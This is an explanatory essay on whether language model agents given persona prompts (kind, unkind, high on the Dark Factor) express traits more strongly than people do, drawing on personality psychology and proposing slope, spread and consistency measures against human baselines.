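# Do language model agents given a persona show its traits more strongly than people do?

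## The question and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take on a personality. A developer describes a character in the model's instructions or trains the character into the model, which then writes and acts more or less as that character would. Psychologists have measured for decades how closely people's traits, such as kindness or diligence, correlate with their behavior. Researchers now ask the same about models, and in particular whether an assigned trait shows more strongly in a model's behavior than the same trait does in a person's.

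In a simple bargaining example, two copies of one model each have to sell the same bicycle to the same buyer, and the only difference is that one copy's instructions describe it as very kind and cooperative, while the other's describe it as very unkind and uncooperative. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) used a task much like this to test GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken. A buyer and a seller haggled over a consumer product, and one side could gain a dollar only if the other lost one. The instructions for the unkind character began "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish, very distrustful" and added three similar adjectives. In the main runs, the buyer and seller had the same character.

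Suppose the unkind copy gets a much higher price for the bicycle than the kind one, or fails to sell it. To call that difference larger than the one between a kind and an unkind person, a researcher needs people who have done the same task, whose kindness has been measured, and who differ in kindness as much as the two copies do. Few adults would say all seven of those adjectives describe them, so the two prompts probably describe a much larger difference in kindness than the one between two ordinary people. If that difference is four times as large but the price gap is only three times as large, each unit of kindness changes the price less in the model than in people.

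That distance cannot be judged from the wording. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting the warmth and dominance of negotiating agents on scales from 0 to 100, and they warn that a step from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as a step from 70 to 80. The gap must also come from the trait. If the model treats the word "uncooperative" simply as an order to refuse deals, it is following an instruction, which has little to do with personality. A string of insulting adjectives may also affect a model in ways that a milder description of the same disposition would not.

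### Models, prompts, personas and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next in a document. Much of that text consists of people talking, arguing and telling stories, so to predict it well the model must simulate many kinds of character. *The persona selection model*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls these simulated characters "personas" and distinguishes them from the computer system that produces them. One can discuss a persona's goals and temper, just as one can discuss Hamlet's without supposing that he exists.

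Post-training, a later stage of training, favours knowledgeable and helpful replies. Anthropic's theory is that this stage refines one character, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. Anthropic leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains. *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 conference paper, also starts from the observation that models can represent many personas but default to a helpful Assistant. A model without an assigned persona therefore already has a default character, which an instruction to be kind reinforces and an instruction to be unkind works against.

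Such an instruction usually goes in the system prompt, a text that the developer puts before the conversation and that applies to everything after it. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers, gives the example "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." A persona prompt assigns a character instead of a job. Developers can also train a character into the model or alter its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. "Persona conditioning" covers all of these methods.

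An agent is a language model that takes actions with consequences over one or more steps. A program, often called a harness, connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a code editor, carries out the commands the model writes, and returns the results. In Keluskar and colleagues' bargaining task, the tools were three commands that let an agent offer a price, accept an offer or end the negotiation. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's record as a series of steps, each containing the model's reasoning, its message, its tool calls and whatever the environment returned.

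Such a record is a different kind of evidence from a questionnaire. Personality psychologists distinguish between self-reports, reports by others, and observed behavior. Studies of models have relied mostly on self-reports because they are easy to collect. *LLM Agents in Interaction* (Frisch and Giulianelli, 2024), an early study with GPT-3.5, combined a questionnaire with a writing task. The model rated statements about its personality on a five-point scale and wrote an 800-word personal story, in some runs after reading a story by an agent with the opposite character.

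The answer to a questionnaire item has no consequences, and a model whose prompt contains the word "agreeable" can score as agreeable by matching words. A model playing a seller in a negotiation has to turn the same word into a price. It then has to respond to the buyer's counteroffers, and by the fifth exchange its choice depends on everything that came before. Many tasks in this field lie between these extremes. In one task in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model proposes how to divide $100 with another player by writing only one whole number. Choices in such games have consequences only within the game, where a refused offer leaves both players with nothing.

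### The Big Five and the D factor

A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way that recurs across occasions and differs between individuals. A single rude remark is not evidence of a trait, and neither is a habit that everybody shares. Zhao and colleagues likewise count an agent's behaviour as trait-like only if it recurs across runs of one task, carries over to other tasks and distinguishes one model from another. They study each model's default style, whereas an assigned trait has to distinguish copies of a single model.

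The standard description of human personality has five dimensions, called the Big Five. Openness runs from conventionality to intellectual curiosity, conscientiousness from carelessness to organisation, and extraversion from reserve to sociability. Agreeableness, on which the kind and unkind sellers differ, runs from antagonism to cooperation, and neuroticism runs from emotional stability to volatility. Most people fall near the middle of each scale, and a person's position on one does little to predict their position on the other four.

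The dimensions grew out of the idea that everyday language already has words for the most important differences between people. Lewis Goldberg therefore described each dimension in 1992 with pairs of opposite adjectives, such as unkind and kind or cold and warm. Researchers have since built prompts for language models from his adjectives. Keluskar and colleagues combine seven pairs with qualifiers of varying strength to get nine levels of a trait, and mostly use the second and the eighth. Frisch and Giulianelli's "analytical" character is at the low end of all five dimensions. They note that this is more extreme than the profiles of real people, who tend to mix high and low scores.

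Studies of selfish behaviour often use another measure, the D factor, short for the Dark Factor of Personality. People who score high on one unpleasant trait, such as greed, spitefulness, sadism or Machiavellianism (a taste for manipulation), tend to score high on others. Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023), in *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core*, treat D as the disposition behind this overlap, much as the general factor of intelligence underlies the overlap between different mental tests. They define a person high in D as someone who pursues personal benefit while ignoring, accepting or maliciously causing harm to others, and who holds beliefs that justify doing so. Benefit includes power, excitement and pleasure as well as money. A typical questionnaire item is "I'm perfectly willing to profit at the expense of others", answered on a five-point scale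 from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, wrote prompts for five levels of D. The lowest describes someone who rarely harms others and puts fairness first, and the highest begins "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests, often at the expense of others". The models then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Ferraz and colleagues could compare the results with those of 4,166 people who had played the same game and filled in a D questionnaire. A human baseline is data of this kind, from people who did the same task and had the trait measured.

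### Four statistics

Comparisons between agents and people depend on a few statistics, which invented figures for the bicycle sale can illustrate.

The *standard deviation* measures how widely values spread around their average. If human sellers get $100 on average with a standard deviation of $10, and the prices follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the sellers get between $90 and $110.

A *correlation*, written r, measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If agreeableness and price correlate at −0.2, a seller who is one standard deviation more agreeable than average gets about 0.2 standard deviations less for the bicycle, or $2.

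*Cohen's d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If unkind sellers get $103 on average and kind sellers $97, with a standard deviation of $10 in each group, d is 0.6.

Researchers use the *odds ratio* for choices between two options. If 75 per cent of kind sellers close a deal, their odds are 3 to 1. If 50 per cent of unkind sellers do, their odds are 1 to 1, and the odds ratio for unkind sellers relative to kind ones is one third. For a graded trait, researchers usually give the odds ratio per standard deviation of the trait.

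Cohen's d needs particular care with agents because copies of a model that share a prompt may ask almost the same price every time. If their standard deviation is $1 instead of $10, the same $6 gap gives a d of 6 instead of 0.6, even though the unkind copies ask no more for the bicycle than unkind people do.

### More extreme, more consistent or different in form

"More strongly" can mean several things, and each needs its own answer. A trait is more *extreme* in agents if the same difference in the trait changes their behaviour more than it changes people's. For example, if the kind and unkind copies differ in kindness as much as two people do, the copies might end up $20 apart while the people end up $6 apart. Researchers call this amplification.

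A trait is more *consistent* if its expression varies less. Unkind people differ from one another, and each is kinder on some days than on others. Vaccaro and Curhan argue that human negotiators drift from their assigned manner because of fatigue, emotion and the other side's behaviour, and that agents can stay warm when the other side is hostile. Consistency is harder to judge in agents than in people because it is unclear what should count as one individual. Frisch and Giulianelli treat every run of the model as a separate agent. One could equally treat a hundred runs with the same prompt as one individual on a hundred occasions, in which case the small variation between runs does not show that agents differ less from each other than people do.

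The trait may also take a different form in agents than in people. An unkind person might concede slowly but eventually accept an offer, while an unkind agent might concede at the normal pace but never accept, or write hostile messages while bargaining exactly as a kind agent would. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, similarly regard a persona as a signal that can change how a model understands and organises a task as well as its tone. They compare the same tasks with and without a persona. Their personas are mostly occupations, such as cardiologist, and they have no human baseline, so they can detect a change of form but not whether people in those occupations would show it too.

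The answers can differ. The average gap between kind and unkind agents could be the same as between kind and unkind people, with the agents behaving far more consistently. Or the average gap could be larger for agents because half of the unkind copies break off the talks while the other half bargain normally.

### Who needs the answer

Social scientists have begun to use agents as stand-ins for people, since thousands of agents cost less than a few hundred volunteers. This works only if agents behave as people do. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) tests how closely the offers of models with personas match those of human players in the ultimatum game. An exaggerated trait would mislead anyone who uses a simulation to plan a study of people. If the simulation gives a d of 0.6, an experimenter would plan for about 45 people in each group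 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the true value among people is 0.2, the experimenter would need nearly 400 in each group.

Developers have a more practical interest. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from an online textbook on training language models, AI companies make small changes to their models' personalities over time to improve users' experience. Businesses that build on these models add their own characters through the system prompt. A company that tells its purchasing agent to be firm needs to know whether the agent will negotiate somewhat harder or never close a deal, and whether it will also be firm when writing to a colleague.

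Showing a trait more strongly than people do may be a defect in an agent that stands in for a person, but an advantage in one used as a product. Vaccaro and Curhan welcome the prospect of agents that are both very warm and very dominant, a combination that negotiation theories recommend but few people can keep up.

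## What research on people predicts about traits and situations

Whether an agent shows a trait too strongly depends on how strongly people show theirs, and people show their traits rather weakly in any single decision. Psychologists have known this since the 1960s, and they developed several theories of when traits affect people's behaviour while debating for decades what it meant. Each theory has implications for a language model with an assigned character.

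### The situationist challenge

The argument over traits and situations began with *Personality and Assessment*, a 1968 book by the psychologist Walter Mischel. He reviewed studies that compared people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another, or with their answers to a personality questionnaire. Some of the evidence came from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat and lie. A child who cheated in one test was only somewhat more likely than other children to cheat in another. Fleeson's 2004 review, *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, reports that the correlations Mischel found between behaviour in different situations were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Psychologists came to call 0.30, the usual upper limit on the correlation between a trait and a single behaviour, the "personality coefficient".

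Suppose half of a group is kinder than average and half of the group stops to help a stranger. If the correlation between being kinder and stopping is 0.30, 65 per cent of the kinder half stop, compared with 35 per cent of the other half. A trait with that correlation accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in the behaviour (0.30 squared is 0.09), which makes the effect sound smaller than it is.

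For the Big Five, the usual figure is lower still. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) cites reviews of human research in which the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. People's stated intention to do something correlates with their doing it at about 0.47. A question about intentions names the action and the setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", whereas a trait question asks whether someone is cautious in general. Persona prompts can differ in the same way. "You are disagreeable" describes a trait, but "you never accept a buyer's first offer" is much closer to an intention, and people would follow through on it more closely too.

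Both critics and supporters of Mischel took the low correlations as a challenge to the idea of character. If traits predict so little, the immediate situation may be the main cause of what people do, a view called situationism. Its most famous illustration became an experiment older than Mischel's book.

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, told 40 men that they were helping with a study of learning. Each had to punish another man's mistakes with electric shocks, moving up one switch at a time on a generator with 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The other man worked for Milgram and received no shocks. Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts, and the other 14 stopped at 300 volts or higher. Milgram later wrote in *The Perils of Obedience*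 that a group of psychiatrists had expected about one person in a thousand to give the highest shock.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects. In a later version, the participant sat in the same room as the victim, and 40 per cent obeyed to the end, down from 65 per cent, according to Scientific American. Researchers have since adapted the experiment for language models.

The 1963 experiment shows how far a situation can push people, and how badly experts predict it. It cannot show that traits matter less than situations, because its main result is the number of people who obeyed, with no comparison between people of different character. All 40 participants heard the same orders, but 14 refused. A yes-or-no choice varies most when people split evenly, and this split of 65 to 35 has 91 per cent of that maximum variance. Something about the men, or about how each understood what was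 happening, must account for the difference.

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, did measure character. They gave 40 theology students questionnaires about their religious outlook and later sent each one to another building to give a short talk. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger, and the others on a different subject. Darley and Batson also told some students they were late, some they were just on time, and some they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, every student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped by the path.

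Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those who were just on time and 10 per cent of those who were late. The topic of the talk made no significant difference. The religious questionnaires did not predict who would stop, but they did predict something about how the students who stopped gave help. A trait can therefore affect how people act even when it has no visible effect on whether they act.

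Forty people are too few to settle whether traits predict helping, however. If a trait and helping correlate at 0.30, a study of this size has slightly less than a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant result. At 0.20, the chance is about 25%. The effect of hurry was easier to detect partly because Darley and Batson could choose how late to make the students but could not change their characters.

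### Two replies: comparing effect sizes and averaging

The situationists had expressed the effect of traits as a correlation but the effect of situations as a difference between groups, usually noting that it was statistically significant. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer made the two comparable by converting the results of well-known social psychology experiments, including those of Milgram and of Darley and Batson, into correlations. These ranged from about 0.36 to 0.42, and the correlation between hurry and helping was 0.39. Anyone who dismisses traits because they correlate with behaviour at 0.30 or 0.40 would therefore have to dismiss these situational effects as well.

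The comparison has a weakness that also affects studies of agents. A correlation grows when the values of the cause are further apart, and an experimenter can set them as far apart as she likes, as can a researcher who assigns traits by prompt. If agreeableness correlates with some behaviour at 0.20 in an ordinary population, and the relation is a straight line, the correlation is 0.38 in a group made up equally of people two standard deviations above the average and people two standard deviations below it. Agreeableness has the same effect on each person in both cases. Agents given "very kind" and "very unkind" prompts are a group of this sort, so a high correlation among them is not by itself evidence of amplification.

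In 1979, Seymour Epstein replied that psychologists had been wrong to use traits to predict single actions. One action depends on mood, chance and many details of the moment, much as the answer to one exam question depends on luck. Judging traits by single actions is like judging an exam by the correlation between two of its questions. Epstein collected data on people's behaviour and feelings over many days and found that the correlations rose steeply as he averaged over more days.

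Psychologists calculate the expected rise with the Spearman-Brown formula. If behaviour on two single occasions correlates at r, then the averages of two sets of k occasions correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.30 and two occasions in each set, the formula gives 0.60 / 1.30, or 0.46. Five occasions give 0.68, ten give 0.81, and 21 give 0.90. A person's average over three weeks of days is therefore highly predictable from their average over another three weeks, even though one day predicts the next only weakly. The formula assumes that every pair of occasions correlates equally, which is more plausible for days in an ordinary life than for occasions as different as a party and a funeral.

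Averaging over several actions improves predictions from a questionnaire less than it improves predictions from past behaviour. If a questionnaire correlates at 0.30 with each single action, and the actions also correlate with one another at 0.30, the questionnaire's correlation with the average of ten actions is 0.49. Including more actions raises this further, but never above 0.55, because the actions have more in common than the questionnaire measures.

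Averaging can make agents look more consistent than people. Running an agent a hundred times costs little, so researchers often report the average of many runs, while each human participant may have made only one decision. If two single runs correlated at 0.30, as in people, two averages of a hundred runs each would correlate at 0.98, purely because of the averaging. The gap in dollars between kind and unkind sellers is safer to compare, because averaging doesn't change its expected size.

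### Traits as distributions

By the 2000s most personality psychologists accepted that a person's single actions vary greatly but their averages are stable. William Fleeson described both facts with what he calls a density distribution. In his studies, people carried small electronic devices for a few weeks and, several times a day, rated from 1 to 7 how well words for each of the Big Five traits described what they were doing at the time. Each person's ratings for a trait formed a distribution, with the average at its centre and a width that reflected how much their behaviour varied.

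The typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other. It varied as much as the person's emotions did. Most people who are extraverted on average spend a good part of the week acting like introverts. But people's averages were stable, correlating at about 0.9 from one week to another.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows that these findings are consistent. If single ratings correlate at only 0.20, the averages from two separate weeks, each with 35 ratings (five a day), should correlate at 0.90.

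This leaves room for people to act out of character. Suppose one seller is kinder on average than another by one standard deviation, and each seller's kindness varies from moment to moment along a bell curve with that same standard deviation. At any given moment, there is about a one in four chance that the seller who is less kind on average is acting more kindly than the other.

The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation in behaviour that comes from stable differences between people. It is 0.5 when behaviour varies as much within a person as between people, and lower when it varies more within a person. Earlier studies cited in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* put it between 0.18 and 0.33 for momentary Big Five behaviour, while the paper's own data gave 0.48 to 0.58. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found values between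 0.31 and 0.55 for older people's behaviours. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) estimated 0.27 from posts by 1,667 Reddit users who had each written in three different forums, though GPT-4o had inferred the personality scores from the text.

The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different situations. People who spend a week at home vary less than people who move between work, sport and family. Measurement error also lowers the estimates, because a careless rating counts as a change in behaviour. No single number can therefore serve as the human value for every comparison with agents, but few of these estimates are much above one half.

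*Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) defines a trait as both a distribution of behaviour and the mechanisms that produce it, such as a person's goals, beliefs and ways of interpreting events. For example, a kind seller who wants to be liked may give a discount to a friendly buyer and turn stubborn with a rude one, while an equally kind seller who hates conflict may do the reverse. Their average behaviour is the same, so copying only the average would miss the difference in how they respond to each buyer.

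### When a situation activates a trait

Trait activation theory is about which situations bring out which traits. Robert Tett and Hal Guterman tested its central principle in 2000, and Tett and Dawn Burnett developed that principle into a theory of behaviour at work in 2003.

For a trait to show, the situation first has to offer a relevant cue. A cue is relevant if people's responses to it, including not responding, reveal how much of the trait they have. The slumped man in Darley and Batson's experiment was a cue for kindness, and walking past him was as informative as stopping. An empty path would have revealed nothing. When a relevant cue is present, people respond in line with their trait, which makes the differences between them visible. Finally, other people or the task itself reward or punish the response, which affects what the person does next time. For example, an employer may welcome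 a salesman's sociability or see it as a distraction from his work.

Tett and Burnett distinguish five features of a situation by how each affects a trait and the trait's value for the job. The examples here use a kind person who sells bicycles in a shop.

| Feature | Effect on the trait | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Calls for the trait as part of doing the job well | A customer needs patient help to choose the right size |
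| Distractor | Brings out the trait in a way that interferes with the job | A lonely customer wants to chat while others are waiting |
| Constraint | Removes opportunities to show the trait | The shop forbids any discount |
| Releaser | Temporarily lifts a constraint | The manager allows one discount at the seller's discretion |
| Facilitator | Makes cues that are already present more noticeable | The shop displays each seller's customer ratings |

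A constraint can hide a large difference in kindness between two sellers. If neither may give a discount, their prices are identical, and a researcher who looks only at prices will conclude that kindness has no effect. When the manager allows discounts, the difference shows up in their prices, although neither seller has changed.

In the 2000 study, Tett and Guterman measured five traits by questionnaire, including risk-taking, empathy and sociability. They asked participants what they would do in written scenarios, and had judges rate how relevant each scenario was to each trait. Traits correlated more closely with intentions in scenarios the judges rated as more relevant. People's intentions were also more consistent between two scenarios when both were relevant to the trait. Participants only wrote down what they intended to do, so their real behaviour could follow traits less closely.

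Evidence closer to behaviour comes from assessment centres, where observers rate job candidates on several exercises. Ratings of the same quality, such as assertiveness, often disagree between exercises. In 2006, Lievens, Chasteen and colleagues combined 30 sets of these ratings in *Large-Scale Investigation of the Role of Trait Activation Theory*. They found that ratings agreed better between exercises that both let candidates show the trait behind the quality being rated. A group discussion and a negotiation can both bring out assertiveness, but a written planning task gives candidates little chance to show it.

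### Strong and weak situations

A situation can be highly relevant to a trait and still leave people little choice. At a red traffic light, cautious and reckless drivers nearly all stop. Mischel proposed in the 1970s that situations differ in strength, meaning how far they dictate what everyone does. Traits should matter little in a strong situation, where people agree on the right response and have good reason to give it, and more in a weak one, where they have to decide for themselves.

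The idea of situational strength was vague for a long time. In 2010, *A Review and Synthesis of Situational Strength in the Organizational Sciences*, by Meyer, Dalal and Hermida, sorted the many ways of measuring it into four aspects. Clarity is how easily people can tell what they should do, and consistency is whether the signals agree. Constraints are limits on people's freedom to act, and consequences are what depends on their choice. Milgram's laboratory scores high on clarity but low on consistency, because the experimenter told participants to continue while the learner protested. That may be why only some of them obeyed.

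In *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, Judge and Zapata (2015) tested both theories together on job performance data. They collected 125 studies that each covered a single occupation and reported the correlation between performance and at least one Big Five trait. They looked up each occupation in a database that rates jobs from 0 to 100 on features such as freedom to make decisions, the seriousness of errors, and competition. They used these ratings to predict the size of the correlation in each study.

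All five traits predicted performance better in jobs that left people free to decide how to work. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.12 on average but an estimated 0.29 in the weakest situations. The corresponding figures were 0.11 and 0.31 for agreeableness, and 0.08 and 0.16 for openness. Where errors had serious consequences or other people's safety was at risk, agreeableness and openness predicted performance less well, but the other three traits predicted it about as well as elsewhere.

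Most of the predictions from trait activation theory also held. Extraversion was more useful in competitive jobs and in jobs that require social skills, and openness was more useful in jobs that require new ideas. Agreeableness helped less in competitive jobs, which is relevant to studies that use bargaining to test kind agents. Contrary to the theory, conscientiousness predicted performance less well in jobs that require attention to detail. When Judge and Zapata split the trait, dutifulness mattered more in such jobs and the drive to achieve mattered less, so a broad trait can contain two tendencies that respond to the same situation in opposite ways.

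Overall, the features that activate specific traits explained more of the differences between studies than the strength of the situation did, with openness as a partial exception. But performance is an indirect measure of behaviour, because it also depends on skill and on what a supervisor values. A trait may change how someone works without changing their performance if its effects cancel out. Jobs also differ in ways that a database does not record, so the results cannot establish that freedom itself lets traits show.

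Other psychologists doubted that the evidence for situational strength was as good as commonly believed. In *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, Cooper and Withey (2009) traced the claim that personality matters least in strong situations to its origins and found that the evidence fell short of it. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) were less critical. They wrote that many studies support the general idea, but that psychologists often treat it as a truism, and its intuitive appeal may have discouraged them from studying it properly.

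The best direct test so far uses cooperation games, in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In *Revisiting situational strength*, Li, Balliet and colleagues (2024) followed a preregistered plan to analyse 301 results from 25,670 participants. Behaviour varied less in strong situations than in weak ones, and less in experimental conditions that raters perceived as stronger. This supports the theory's claim that strong situations make people behave more alike. It does not by itself show that traits predict behaviour less well in strong situations, as the theory also claims. A situation could reduce random variation without changing the trait's effect, which would increase the correlation between trait and behaviour.

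In the 2025 dissertation *Unlocking Personality*, Li studied dishonesty for money and found that strong situations do not always restrict variation between people. They may increase it when they also offer a good opportunity to express a trait. For instance, a large reward for a lie that nobody can detect has clear consequences, but it may tempt some people much more than others.

### Predictions for an agent with an assigned trait

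These theories describe people who already have a trait. Applying them to language model agents means assuming that an assigned trait works like a natural one. If a prediction fails, that assumption may be wrong.

Human correlations give a first estimate of how much a persona should change an agent's behavior. In the earlier bicycle sale, prices among human sellers had a standard deviation of $10 and correlated with agreeableness at −0.2. If a kind and an unkind prompt put two agents two standard deviations above and below the human average, and if agents respond to the trait as people do, the unkind agent should get about $8 more. A gap of $30 would be clear amplification, while a gap of $3 would mean that the agents show the trait less than people do, however unpleasant their messages are. Situationism predicts that a change in circumstances, such as a deadline or an order from a superior,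 should move the price at least as much as a change of persona. It also predicts that an agent's rank among other agents in one task will only weakly predict its rank in a very different one.

According to Whole Trait Theory, an agent with a realistic trait should often act out of character. An agent playing an unkind seller should sometimes be generous, and its behaviour should vary across situations about as much as one person's does. This variation is a better test than the intraclass correlation, which rises whenever a researcher picks extreme personas. Agents with the same average behaviour should also react differently to the same situation, as people do. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) argue that a fixed persona cannot reproduce these differences, because the model receives the same description of the person in every situation and has to fill in the rest.

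Trait activation theory predicts that a trait affects behaviour mainly in situations with cues relevant to that trait. A prompt to be kind should therefore change how an agent responds to a buyer who mentions that she has lost her job, but hardly change how it converts a price from euros to dollars. If the prompt changes behaviour equally in both tasks, the agent is applying a description everywhere instead of responding to cues. If the agent shows more kindness than people do, but only in relevant situations, its behaviour would be easier to reconcile with a trait.

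Researchers can test the effect of situational strength on agents by changing one sentence in the task. Adding "sell at the listed price" should shrink the difference between kind and unkind sellers, and removing it should restore the difference. In people, the estimated effect of some traits more than doubled in weak situations, so two studies of agents could differ by that much just because one gave more detailed instructions. A comparison between agents and people is fair only if both received equally detailed instructions.

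The persona prompt complicates this last prediction because it is part of the agent's situation as well as the source of its trait. It gives clear instructions on how to behave, and often nothing else in the task contradicts them. By the standards of Meyer, Dalal and Hermida, such a prompt resembles a strong situation more than a disposition. Copies with the same prompt should then behave almost identically, and copies with opposite prompts should differ sharply, just as drivers behave differently at red and green lights without differing in character. This effect should be weaker when developers have trained the character into the model and the agent sees no instruction to show it. If prompted and trained agents with equally strong traits behave alike, the wording of the prompt is probably not what makes their behaviour extreme.

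## Measuring amplification against a human baseline

A group of agents can differ from people in its average behaviour, how much a trait changes that behaviour, how much its members vary, and how consistently each member acts across situations. Researchers who measure only one of these can call the same agents exaggerated or bland, depending on which they pick.

### Level, slope, spread and consistency

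The *level* of a group of agents is the distance between its average and the human average, in human standard deviations (SD):

level = (mean of agents − mean of people) / SD of people

If human sellers get $100 for the bicycle on average with a standard deviation of $10, agents that get $105 have a level of +0.5. This measure is called Glass's Δ. It resembles Cohen's d but divides by the human standard deviation alone, so low variation among agents cannot inflate it. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) used it to compare people with their "digital twins", copies of GPT-4.1 that were each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 measures, the twins' average differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations. A level alone is not evidence of a trait, because agents may ask for more money than people whatever their character.

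The *slope ratio* measures amplification:

slope ratio = (change in agents' behaviour per unit of trait) / (change in people's behaviour per unit of trait)

The natural unit for a trait is one standard deviation among people. The slope is the change in behavior per unit of the trait, and the ratio is the agents' slope divided by the human slope. A ratio above 1 means amplification, and a ratio between 0 and 1 means that the trait shows less in agents than in people. The ratio is unreliable when the human slope is close to zero. If unkindness adds 20 cents per standard deviation to people's prices and $1 to agents' prices, the ratio is 5, but the difference is only 80 cents. Readers therefore need both slopes as well as the ratio.

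For a yes-or-no choice, such as accepting an offer in the ultimatum game, researchers usually express the slope in log odds (the logarithm of the odds). If a one-standard-deviation increase in a trait doubles the odds in agents and multiplies them by 1.5 in people, the slope ratio is 0.69 / 0.41, or 1.7. Like Cohen's d, a log-odds slope gets steeper when there is less random variation, so agents that choose with little randomness can have a steeper slope than people even if the trait influences both equally.

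The *spread ratio* compares how much the members of each group vary:

spread ratio = SD of agents / SD of people

Peng and colleagues found a ratio below 1 on 154 of their 164 measures, although each twin was given a different person's answers.

*Consistency across situations* needs data on the same individuals in several situations. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

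Since extreme personas raise this figure, researchers should compare the variation within individuals as well.

Many studies of agents repeat one situation instead of varying it, so they don't measure the same thing as the human studies. In *Stable Personas* (2026), which tested models including GPT 5.1, the assigned persona accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in trait scores, and differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for about 7 per cent. The human estimates in the previous section ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, but those people were moving between situations and, unlike the personas, had not been chosen to differ in intensity. When circumstances change, models may be less steady than people. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), which put models such as Claude Sonnet 4 in different places and life events, the models' trait scores often shifted in the same direction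 as people's but much further.

### Amplified and compressed at once

Suppose that people and agents each sell the bicycle in several situations, and that unkindness is distributed in the same way in both groups. These figures are invented:

| | People | Agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $100 | $105 | Level +0.5 |
| Added price per SD of unkindness | $2 | $4 | Slope ratio 2 |
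| SD of prices | $10 | $4.10 | Spread ratio 0.41 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.40 | 0.94 | Agents more consistent |

Unkindness affects the agents' prices twice as strongly as it affects people's, yet the agents' prices vary less than half as much. Unkindness explains only 4 per cent of the variance in people's prices. The rest comes from other differences between sellers and between sales, such as skill, mood and how badly someone needs the money. The agents have almost none of that other variation, so their prices vary less overall despite the stronger effect of unkindness.

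Cohen's d would badly exaggerate the amplification here, because it grows when agents behave alike. Between sellers one standard deviation above and one below the average in unkindness, d is about 0.4 for people and 8 for agents. It is twenty times as large for agents because the trait's effect is twice as large and their behaviour varies a tenth as much. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) warn in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the low variance of model data generally distorts standardised effects and significance tests. They also cite two large comparisons, covering 156 and 70 experiments, in which models overestimated the size of the human effects.

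The spread ratio depends on which personas the researcher picks. If half of the agents were three standard deviations above average in unkindness and half were three below, the standard deviation of their prices would be about $12. The spread ratio would then be 1.2, but the slope ratio would still be 2.

Real data show the same combination. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, took 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey and described each one to a model by 31 attributes, including country, age, health and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as that person, and Suchecki and Florès compared the answers with the person's own. They measured how much variance the attributes explained in each group, as a share of the total variance in people's answers:

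explained variance = R² × variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers

R² is the proportion of a group's own variance that the attributes predict.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the attributes | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance left unexplained | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The attributes explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's, even though the models' answers varied less overall. If there were only one attribute, explained variance would grow with the square of the slope relating it to the answers, so the models' slopes would be about 1.6 to 1.8 times as steep as people's. This conversion is only a rough guide because there were 31 attributes.

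The averages hide large differences between questions. On whether children should learn obedience, the attributes produced more variance in each model's answers than the total variance in people's answers. On interest in politics, they produced less variance than in people, because GPT-5-mini chose "Quite interested" for 89 per cent of its respondents. Careless or changeable answers by people cannot easily explain the overall gap. Suchecki and Florès calculated that, to explain it, more than three quarters of the variation in people's answers to a typical question would have to be noise. But their models only answered questions, so the results may not apply to agents that act.

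### Matching the dose

The survey respondents' attributes were known, but nobody knows which position in the human distribution a prompt such as "you are extremely unkind" describes. It could mean the least kind person in 50, about two standard deviations below average, or the least kind in 30,000, about four below.

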